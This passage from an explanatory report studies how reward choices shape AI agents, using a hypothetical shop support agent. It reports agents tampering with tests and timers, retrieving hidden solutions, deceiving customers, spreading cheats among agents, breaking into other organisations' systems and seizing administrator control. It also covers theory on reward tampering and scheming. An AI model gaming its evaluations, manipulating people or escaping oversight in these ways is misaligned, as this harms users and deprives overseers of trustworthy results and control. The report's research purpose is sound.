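In the example, that share is 2%, and B's step advantage drops from 0.38 to about 0.03. In the researchers' own comparison over three seeds, the small model's success rate on ALFWorld was 87.5% with GiGPO and 92.7% with ECPO. On WebShop, the rates were 64.6% and 71.9%. With the larger model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. More attempts per task helped both methods, but ECPO still led with ten attempts, 94.5% to 90.6%.

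*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar weight from statistical theory. The weight keeps the step credit when the chosen action explains the differences in results and shrinks it when later randomness explains them.

More data would solve the problem of lucky actions, but not the problem of a log that omits something important. Zhang proves that it may be impossible to tell from text records alone even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the support agent can see stock levels that the log doesn't record. It offers a replacement when the kettle is in stock and a refund when it isn't, and every customer is satisfied. Perhaps a refund would have satisfied everyone, while a replacement satisfies only those whose kettle is in stock. Or perhaps a replacement would have satisfied everyone, while a refund satisfies only those whose kettle is out of stock. The log is identical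 in both cases, so no method of dividing credit can distinguish them. To do that, the trainer would have to record the stock levels or vary the offers at random.

### Results that other people decide

Like the puzzles and AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop have one agent each and almost no outside causes. WebShop resembles the shop owner's business only in name, because a program sets the reward by checking whether the product the agent bought matches the request. Success in WebShop may also depend heavily on learning the simulator's conventions. In the *RELACE* comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no training on either task, completed 86% of the ALFWorld chores but only 25% of the WebShop purchases. A trained model with 1.5 billion parameters completed far more of the purchases.

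The remaining luck in these simulators comes mostly from the agent's later actions and shrinks as the agent improves, but the luck in a customer's decision to renew doesn't shrink this way. Since the trainer can't replay an interaction with a real customer, it would also have to treat different customers as if they were in the same situation.

Suppose the trainer did that, using the earlier figures in which a better reply raises renewals from 80% to 80.2%. The choice of reply then explains about six millionths of the variation in renewals. If the trainer could compute a weight like ECPO's or AdaStep's exactly, it would reduce the step credit to almost nothing and leave the agent with the whole-attempt credit, which is as noisy as before. But the trainer can't compute the weight exactly with only eight conversations. Even if two replies were equally good, chance alone would make the choice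 between them appear to explain a seventh of the variation on average, so most of the step credit the agent received would be noise.

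## How do agents exploit narrow targets?

Better credit assignment helps an agent learn whatever behavior its reward favors, including behavior that exploits flaws in the reward. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to predict which parts of its work an AI agent will neglect.

### A model of neglected work

In the model, good work has N separate qualities, and the trainer's evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort, which for a language model means computation. Putting more effort into a quality improves it, with diminishing returns. Each quality i has a value wᵢ to the trainer, and it also has a weight rᵢ in the reward if the evaluation covers it.

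The agent's behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what it has already absorbed of the trainer's aims. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share that depends on the evaluation. The agent therefore acts as if an evaluated quality had the weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unevaluated one had only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing by the true value wᵢ gives the *distortion index*:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers quality i

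Dᵢ = 1 − λ if it does not

Unevaluated qualities always have the lowest index. Because effort is limited, the agent shifts some of it from them to the other qualities. Wang and Huang prove that, as long as the agent puts some effort into every quality, each unevaluated one gets less than the trainer would choose, and the work as a whole is worth less than it could be. An evaluated quality can get too much effort. For example, if human raters can't tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward overweights pleasing people, and the agent learns to flatter.

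Suppose the support agent has two duties, answering tickets and warning the warehouse, and each produces value equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. In an eight-hour day, spending four hours on each produces the highest total value, 4. The evaluation covers only tickets, with a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5, so the agent gives tickets a weight of 1 and warnings a weight of 0.5. It divides its time so that the last minute on each duty adds the same weighted value. Here, that makes the hours proportional to the squares of the weights, so the agent spends 6.4 hours on tickets and 1.6 on warnings. The total value is 3.79, a loss of 5%. At λ = 0.9, the agent spends about five minutes a day on warnings and the loss is 23%.

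A trainer can estimate the index before releasing an agent. If the reward comes from a learned scoring model, the trainer can calculate how much the score changes when one quality changes and ask experts or users how much that quality matters. To estimate λ, the trainer must compare how the agent behaves with and without the evaluation.

Wang and Huang call this neglect reward hacking, but every activity in their model does some good, so it counts as distortion in this report. Their model doesn't include manipulation, such as the false refund promise, though they conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would gain more by making its work hard to assess than by doing it better. They give only a partial argument for this conjecture.

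### What happens as agents get more tools

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, which is whether the agent uses the tool correctly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent passes the right order number from the search tool to the refund tool. If T is the number of tools and α the share of pairs that interact, then

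N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2

With α at 0.1, ten tools give at least 14.5 qualities and a hundred tools give at least 595. An evaluation that covers one quality per tool would then cover at most 69% of the qualities with ten tools and 17% with a hundred. As the number of tools grows, coverage falls toward zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of that number.

Wang and Huang expect budgets to grow that slowly. Connecting a new tool takes a small, fixed amount of work, while testing it alongside every existing tool takes more work with each tool added. They assume that each quality takes its own minimum amount of work to check, but a single check can cover many interactions. For example, AppWorld's tests inspect the final state of a simulation with nine apps, so nobody has to list the ways the apps might interact.

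They answer this objection by counting a single score as only one dimension of feedback, K = 1, however sophisticated the evaluator. By that count, profit would cover almost nothing. But the agent in their first theorem also maximizes a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and the result there depends on which qualities the reward puts weight on. Profit may have other faults, but it can cover several qualities despite being a single number, because a botched refund and a missing warning can both lower it.

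The assumption about interactions is also doubtful, because it keeps α constant however many tools the agent has. A refund tool interacts with an order search, but a weather tool interacts with very little. If no tool interacts with more than ten others, N is at most 6T, and a budget proportional to the number of tools can keep coverage constant. Wang and Huang rule out only the extreme case in which no tools interact.

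Lower coverage can increase or reduce the loss, depending on λ. Suppose there are many duties like the two in the example, all equally valuable. With λ at 0.5, the loss peaks at just under 6% when the evaluation covers a third of them, then shrinks toward zero as coverage falls, because the agent relies increasingly on what it absorbed earlier. With λ at 0.99, reducing coverage from a half to a hundredth raises the loss from 29% to 80%. The warning about tools therefore applies mainly to agents whose behavior depends almost entirely on the reward. Wang and Huang suggest testing the warning by giving one model progressively more tools and measuring unscored qualities, but did not run that experiment.

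### Why leaving things out is not automatically safe

A trainer who accepts some neglect may still hope that doing better on a narrow reward never makes things worse overall. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when that is true. They call a reward *unhackable*, relative to the true reward, if no change of policy raises its average return while lowering the average return on the true reward.

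Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth half as much. This reward is therefore hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the reward is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because a set of rooms with a higher score is never worth less to the owner than one with a lower score.

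This safety disappears if the robot can act at random, as language models do when they choose their messages. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else scores 0.6 on average, and its work is worth 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5 on average, but its work is worth 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent may follow any policy, including random ones, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. An average return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. When two such sums have different weights, some small change in behavior will raise one and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score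 close to the maximum. Potential-based shaping is unhackable because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, which preserves their ranking.

If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable rewards exist. But the attic example shows that a trainer can easily miss them, even with only three rooms and no randomness.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts differences of any size, and behavior that training would never find. Under this definition, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave more plates dirty, even though that is no reason to worry about the robot. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who trained agents on nine deliberately imperfect rewards and saw reward hacking in five.

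The theorem applies to profit as much as to closed tickets, since profit doesn't rank policies exactly as the owner would either. It gives no reason to prefer a broad outcome unless that outcome matches the true objective, but it does refute the idea that a reward is safe because it is narrow. Most of the evidence on how often agents exploit narrow rewards comes from software.

### Coding agents and their tests

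Tests suit reinforcement learning because they run in seconds and return a clear pass or fail. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that in 2025 the evaluation organization METR found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of the tasks it gave OpenAI's o3 model. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 copied the answer from a reference program instead of computing it, and later tampered with the timer. According to the essay, older systems came across exploits by chance, but newer models often reason explicitly about how they will be graded.

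Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model, found exploits during training. For some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from working software, asked the model to rebuild it and rewarded it for passing the tests. As the model improved, it found shortcuts. In one case it recovered details of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and in another it reconstructed a software library's interface from compiled code. The rebuilt features may have worked well, but Cursor wanted the model to learn to program, and the model could earn the same reward by searching for traces of existing code.

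In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the newest comparison across models. It reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. The rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in this table come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a news report on the same tests.

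| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Other tests from 2026 found higher rates, even among models from the companies that did best here. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from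 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a coding benchmark in June. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

These figures measure different things. Cursor's 63% is a share of successes on a benchmark whose solutions an agent could look up, while Gray Swan's rates are shares of all runs. Task difficulty also matters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require a sequence of tool calls, with some tasks linked into longer chains. According to Rogero, a key finding was that models that behave well on the standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions.

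It is not clear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero found that they mostly did in Cursor's audit and on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, with one model family as an exception in each, but that they cheated less on SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks. Almost all of these cheating rates come from tests of finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of training on a narrow reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research examined that effect more directly and found that, as training went on, o3 increasingly followed what it had been taught about the grader's preferences when these conflicted with people's instructions.

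### Does learned cheating spread?

Fixing the tests that a coding agent has learned to fool may not be enough if the agent has also learned to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic published a study of this problem in November 2025. According to Rogero, learning to reward hack greatly increased other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

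*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes an experiment on whether a model trained on mildly harmful cheating will also cheat when doing so causes serious harm. The researchers used language models to write 8,993 tasks, each of which explained how the reward worked, listed the available commands and made clear that the exploit was unethical and forbidden. In one task, a drone surveying a burned warehouse earned a point for every hot spot it photographed, and it carried a torch that could create more. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating that did minor harm, such as a misleading weather forecast that left someone out in the rain. They then tested it on tasks where cheating required serious harm, such as forging an eviction notice. The training raised its rate of successful cheating on these tasks from 28% to 78%.

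In a similar test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 only on tasks without any oversight. Its success rate at cheating on tasks where it had to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. This is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a list of tricks. But the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and the model learned from ready-made examples of cheating. An agent that finds an occasional exploit during ordinary training gets a much weaker training signal for cheating.

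Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

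After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. When agents moved to a different problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A trainer whose agents share notes would therefore have to remove a cheat from the record as well as reject it.

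### The case for narrow targets

Narrow targets still have advantages. When an agent exploits a test, the failure concerns one task, and a programmer can read the code, find the trick and repair the test. The possible gain is also limited, because a test gives a reward of at most 1, while profit has no such limit. If the agent solves a task honestly with probability p, a trick that always works adds only 1 − p to its average reward.

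This limit protects easy tasks much better than hard ones. If the agent solves a task 90% of the time, a trick that always works has an advantage of only 0.1. If the agent solves it 5% of the time, the advantage is 0.95. This fits Thaman's finding about harder versions. It also complicates the advice from the AppWorld study, which got better results by keeping the hardest tasks in training, because a trick would have the largest advantage on those tasks.

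Limiting an agent's reward doesn't limit the damage it can do, either. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked several organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks. The models were apparently looking for ways to cheat on tests, so even a narrow target gave them a reason to break into other people's computers.

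Some cheats are easy to check for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable exploits into a set of programming tasks, so that a program can count every time an agent uses one. This method misses exploits that nobody planted. When NIST, the US standards institute, searched old agent logs for cheating, human reviewers confirmed each case, but NIST warned that its search tool could have missed others. Asking the agent is also unreliable, because the models in AISI's tests did not always disclose what they had done. Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but Rogero notes that including this check in the reward can teach a model to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

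Attempts to stop agents from cheating have had mixed results. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under one of the warnings, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

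OpenAI had a similar experience before the Hugging Face attack, when its models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. After a crash revealed this in early July, OpenAI closed the gaps and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

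A more promising repair, *inoculation prompting*, changes what the model learns from an exploit. The trainer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that does it is following instructions rather than breaking a rule. Rogero reports that this was more successful than other methods at stopping the spread of misconduct, but that it has gaps and researchers don't fully understand why it works.

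Developers seem able to reduce cheating rates. In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks. Five months later, GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and a model that rarely cheats in known scenarios may still use exploits that those scenarios don't cover.

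Nearly all of this evidence concerns manipulation, which usually leaves a trace. The shop's owner could catch false refund promises by comparing the agent's messages with the payment records. Neglect is harder to catch. An agent that never warns the warehouse breaks no rule and leaves nothing suspicious in its log, so a monitor that looks for cheating would not flag it.

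## Does a broad outcome leave less to exploit, or give the agent more to control?

Rewarding renewals instead of closed tickets would penalize that neglect, because customers who keep receiving faulty kettles eventually cancel. It would also penalize the false refund promises. Suppose a false promise raises the share of customers who stay silent for a week from 70% to 90%, but lowers the share who renew from 80% to 60% once the refund fails to arrive. An agent would then learn to make the promise if rewarded for silence, but not if rewarded for renewals.

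A renewal depends on many things going right over a year, so faking one of them usually gains the agent little. The renewal also reflects qualities of good service that nobody thought to list. But Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to renewals too, so breadth can reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Breadth also has a drawback, because the agent can gain by influencing anything that helps to produce the result. For a renewal, that includes the customer's beliefs, the cancellation process and the shop's records.

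### Control incentives

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could gain reward by changing that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al., 2021) analyzes these incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from the agent's decision, through the variables it affects, to the agent's reward.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the decision does not affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive over it.

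An older definition asked only whether the agent would benefit if it could set the variable by magic. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring one about. Carey and colleagues' definition compares two expected rewards:

E[U | c] ≠ E[U with X as it would be under d | c]

Here U is the reward, c is what the agent knows when it decides, and d is some alternative decision. The agent follows its best policy on both sides, but on the right, X alone takes the value that d would have given it. For example, imagine that the lecture stays offline but attendance drops to what it would have been with an online lecture. If the expected test results change, the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. (Formally, the inequality must hold for every best policy, in at least one situation that can arise.)

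Such an incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path from the decision through X to the reward. Here are simple diagrams for two of the support agent's targets:

```
Target: ticket marked resolved
  reply → customer's answer or silence → ticket status → reward
  reply → customer's trust in the shop

Target: customer renews
  reply → customer's trust in the shop → renewal → reward
  reply → customer's beliefs about canceling → renewal
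  reply → notes to colleagues → what the warehouse ships → renewal
  rival shop's price → renewal
```

Under the ticket target, the customer's trust is not on any path to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing it, though it may still damage trust as a side effect. (Carey and colleagues later added a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's effects, intended or not.) Under the renewal target, the agent gains from higher trust, and the diagram is the same whether it earns that trust by solving problems or by flattering customers and falsely reassuring them.

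The owner often wants the agent to have a control incentive. She wants it to influence what the warehouse ships, and only the renewal target gives it a reason to. The rival's price also affects renewals, but the diagram has no arrow to it from the agent's reply. If the owner gave the agent a tool for publishing price comparisons, the rival might change its price in response, and the diagram would need a new arrow. The agent can therefore have more things worth controlling because it has more tools, as well as because its target is broader.

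These diagrams are better for ruling out incentives than for proving they exist. As Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. An arrow also doesn't show how strong the effect is. The renewal diagram has more paths than the ticket diagram, but some may be too weak to matter.

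### False records and harmful successes

An agent can manipulate a measure by falsifying the record, or by actually achieving the recorded result through means the owner would reject. Everitt and colleagues similarly distinguish tampering with the reward process from "gaming" a reward function. Tampering means improperly influencing the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains that program, or that program's inputs. For example, in some versions of a Super Mario game, a particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code, so a capable agent could set its own score.

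The support agent would falsify a record if it marked an open ticket as resolved. If it falsely told a customer that canceling takes six weeks and a signed letter, and she renewed to avoid the trouble, the renewal would be real but obtained by harmful means. The table gives the likely effect of five hypothetical acts on each target.

| What the agent does | Manipulation | Raises resolved tickets? | Raises renewals? |
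|---|---|---|---|
| Marks an open ticket as resolved | False record | Yes | No |
| Enters a renewal that never happened | False record | No | Only if nobody checks the payments |
| Promises a refund that nobody ordered | Harmful means | Yes | No, once the customer finds out |
| Says that canceling takes six weeks | Harmful means | Hardly | Yes |
| Says that a rival's kettles catch fire | Harmful means | No | Yes |

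Broad results tend to be harder to fake because other people keep records of them. A ticket's status is one field in a database that the agent can edit, but when a customer renews a subscription, the bank also has a record of the payment. The protection comes from that independent record, so measuring profit helps little if the trainer reads it from a single spreadsheet that the agent can edit. A narrow measure can have the same protection if the trainer stores it where the agent can't access it.

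Rewarding a broad outcome also discourages harmful methods when the harm lowers the result before the reward arrives, as with the false refunds. If the harm never lowers the result, a broad outcome makes the problem worse. The customer who believes that canceling takes six weeks may never learn otherwise, and the rival's losses aren't counted in the shop's renewals. An agent rewarded for closed tickets has little reason to tell either lie. Researchers have since tested agents on sales, votes and profit, where this kind of manipulation is possible.

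The available fixes also work better against false records than against lying to customers. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that give the agent nothing to gain by tampering. In one, the agent evaluates its plans with its current reward function, so a plan to replace that function with a more generous one scores no higher. But this doesn't stop the agent from lying to customers about cancellations, because the current reward function gives a high score to the renewals that result.

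### Broad for the company, narrow for society

Profit is the broadest measure on the shop's list, but it covers only part of what matters to the people the shop affects. If the agent keeps a customer from canceling a £40 membership she no longer wants, the shop gains £40 at her expense.

In the linear model from incentive economics, suppose the agent divides its effort between solving problems and obstructing cancellations, and a unit of either adds the same amount to profit, so g = (1, 1). For an owner who cares only about profit, f is also (1, 1), so the measure has no distortion. For society, obstruction only moves money from one person to another, so f = (1, 0). These are the weights in Holmström's example of manipulation, so society gets at most half of the possible surplus.

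The shop's owner also wants to treat her customers decently, so profit is a distorted target for her too. A company without that aim could find profit an excellent target and have no business reason to change it.

### Does noise protect against manipulation?

An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn from effects that it can't detect. The noise in renewals that prevents the agent from learning better service might therefore also prevent it from learning manipulation. Detecting a rise in renewals of 0.2 percentage points would take about 627,000 episodes of each behavior, whether the rise came from a lie or an honest improvement.

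This protection is weakest against the most effective lies, because larger effects are easier to detect through noise, whether or not the behavior is honest. As an invented example, if telling customers that canceling takes six weeks raises renewals by 5 points, about 1,000 episodes of each behavior are enough to detect the effect. A company with a few thousand renewals a year could then teach its agent to lie long before it could teach it to write slightly better replies. Obstruction may well have the larger effect, because it acts directly on the customer's decision, while one good reply is a small part of a year's experience.

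Noise can also keep training from removing a bad habit the model already has. If the model flatters customers because of its earlier training, and flattery *lowers* renewals by 0.2 points, the trainer needs the same 627,000 episodes to detect the drop.

A capable model needs less trial and error. It has learned from its training text that people cancel subscriptions less often when canceling is difficult. If the owner tells it to maximize renewals, or it has learned on other tasks to look for whatever raises its score, it can work out the lie before trying it. Everitt and colleagues make the same argument about tampering. People can easily see how the exploits would produce reward, so there is no reason in principle why an advanced learning system could not.

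The same knowledge would help the model find honest ways to keep customers. Whether it uses them depends on the goals it learned in earlier training, which a noisy renewal signal does little to change. An owner who relies on noise for safety is therefore assuming that the agent doesn't understand the business.

### Rewards taken from the world

The best-known argument for rewarding real results is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, and each has since cofounded a company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia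 Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded rewards*, which come from the measured consequences of an action. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anyone has seen its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. With grounded rewards, a recipe assistant would be rewarded when the user reports that the cake was tasty, not when a cook approves the recipe. The many possible signals they list include both narrow and broad outcomes, such as profit, sales, exam results, likes and energy consumption.

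Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from narrow outcomes. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs, many written by human mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. It then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that an agent can learn far more from results than from human examples. But a proof checker is almost noiseless and very hard to fool, while profit is noisy and an agent can raise it dishonestly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones.

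Silver and Sutton also recognize that a single fixed signal would not make an agent do what its user wants. They propose that a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination would then change gradually in response to the user's satisfaction. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened, much as people revise one another's goals when they see someone gaming the system. They say that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

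The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the plan in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, he writes, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. A broader outcome can make the measure harder to fake but give the agent more to control. If the trainer replaced the tracker with a thorough medical examination, the paint shaker would no longer work, but forced exercise still would, and the agent would also gain from controlling the user's diet and sleep.

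Byrnes argues that user feedback does not fix this, because the agent could gain reward by pressuring the user to give good feedback. In a causal diagram, feedback that adjusts the reward lies on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, so adding it creates a new control incentive. If every available combination of signals rewards dangerous behavior, no method of choosing among them will find a safe one.

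The two sides disagree mainly about how long people will be able to correct the reward. Byrnes accepts that turning an agent off, changing its reward and trying again works today and will keep working for a while. He expects this to fail once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. Results from 2026 give each view some support. Some developers' newest models cheated much less than earlier ones, but OpenAI's models got around one of the company's fixes within days.

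Byrnes writes about future agents that learn almost everything by reinforcement. He considers today's language models less worrying because they learn most of their behavior from human text, so a model that seems kind probably is, more or less. His argument therefore applies only partly to the shop's agent, but it applies more as reinforcement learning accounts for more of what such agents can do.

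Byrnes also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would remove much of the incentive to control people, but also the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. MONA, another DeepMind method, has a similar drawback because it relies on an overseer to judge each step. Byrnes thinks that is too limiting, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals.

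### The pressure to reward results

Even a trainer who accepts Byrnes's argument may find it hard to give up training on results. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, illustrates this with an agent that writes code. The trainer can read the code and the agent's explanation of it, or run the code and watch resource use and users' reactions for an hour. Running the code is extremely informative, and becomes more valuable as the agent gets too good for the trainer to judge its work by reading. But training on the results also favors agents that hide errors, alter logs or manipulate users' reports. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 40% chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same methods. He also warned against training on failures that are discovered late.

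Even a target that covers only an hour can give an agent an incentive to seek control. A broader target extends that incentive to more people and longer periods.

A company does have its own reasons to fix such an agent, because software with hidden faults still fails and customers eventually complain. This incentive works for harm that costs the company money, but it is weak for a lie about a rival's kettles or any deception that customers never discover.

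Christiano and Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, also debated whether AI systems will end up pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Ngo doubted that trainers could run year-long tasks often enough to teach an agent a goal such as "reduce reported crime". He expected them to train the agent on many short tasks, where it would learn something more general, such as following instructions, and then apply it to long tasks. He also distinguished feedback that trainers can collect often enough for training from checks that take more work, which people can make on a finished system. An agent that has never trained on those checks has had no practice at gaming them.

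Christiano answered that "follow instructions" and "do what the person giving instructions would rate highly" produce the same behavior on most tasks. Where they differ, the agent that seeks high ratings gets more reward. He added that developers would try several training methods and keep the one that did best on the expensive checks, which selects for agents that pass those checks by whatever means. Ngo thought this selection would be weak because each round takes so long. He also expected agents to learn to follow instructions early in training, before they were any good at fooling people.

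Neither man thought argument alone could settle this. OpenAI and Apollo Research later found that o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over people's instructions as training went on. This is one piece of evidence for Christiano's side, but it comes from one model and concerns a reward that the model could learn quickly.

This debate would still apply to a company that chose a broader target. Christiano pointed out to Ngo that making money, gaining users and surviving for a long time are easily measured goals too. Companies are good at pursuing them because quick proxies, such as this month's sales, lead fairly smoothly to the long-term result. An AI agent could use the same proxies to pursue profit much more effectively than it could pursue the owner's wish to treat customers decently, which has no such proxy.

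### Do longer episodes teach longer goals?

Broad outcomes usually take longer to arrive, so an agent trained on them needs longer episodes. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether longer episodes make a model more likely to care about what happens after the episode ends. Such goals could lead to *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later.

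Suppose each episode lasts a month. Training then penalizes a model that ignores the effects of its actions later in the month, but nothing that happens after the month ends can change its reward. A model that gives up reward this month for something it wants next year scores worse, so training pushes against that goal just as it would with five-minute episodes, unless the model pursues high reward now as a way of reaching the goal. The longer episode does give the model a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt would pay off within the month.

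Carlsmith nevertheless thinks longer episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because it gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He calls this intuition very hazy and says it isn't clear how to justify it.

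Few trainers could run enough year-long episodes to train on a company's annual profit. As Carlsmith notes, they could instead reward the agent now for behavior that they *expect* to raise profit later. This avoids the delay, but the end of the episode no longer limits the agent's goals. If the training works as intended, the agent comes to care about results that arrive long after its last reward.

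The trainer's forecast may also reveal little about which long-term goal the agent is learning. In Carlsmith's example, an evaluator can tell that a model's behavior will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to outsiders. A reward given after three years could account for that harm if somebody measured it. The shop's owner would face the same problem if she based the agent's reward on a manager's estimate of how long each customer will stay. The manager might give the same high score to a customer who is happy with the service and to one who believes she can't cancel.

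## What have agents done when rewarded for sales, votes, profit or users' reactions?

A salesperson on commission can gain by exaggerating if the customer finds out only after paying. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models learn to do the same. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured how often the models' messages were misleading.

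### Training on simulated audiences

In the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronics product and wrote two sales pitches for it. Twenty simulated shoppers read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all the shoppers, using a different character description for each. The elections task used candidates' biographies instead of product descriptions, and the social media task used news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

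El and Zou compared two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the pitch that most shoppers preferred, discards the other and trains the model to reproduce the winner, including the reasoning that led to it. This resembles a policy-gradient update with a reward of 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser and no baseline. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each shopper wrote about the two pitches:

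loss = −log π(winning pitch | product) − λ Σ log π(shopper's thoughts | product, both pitches)

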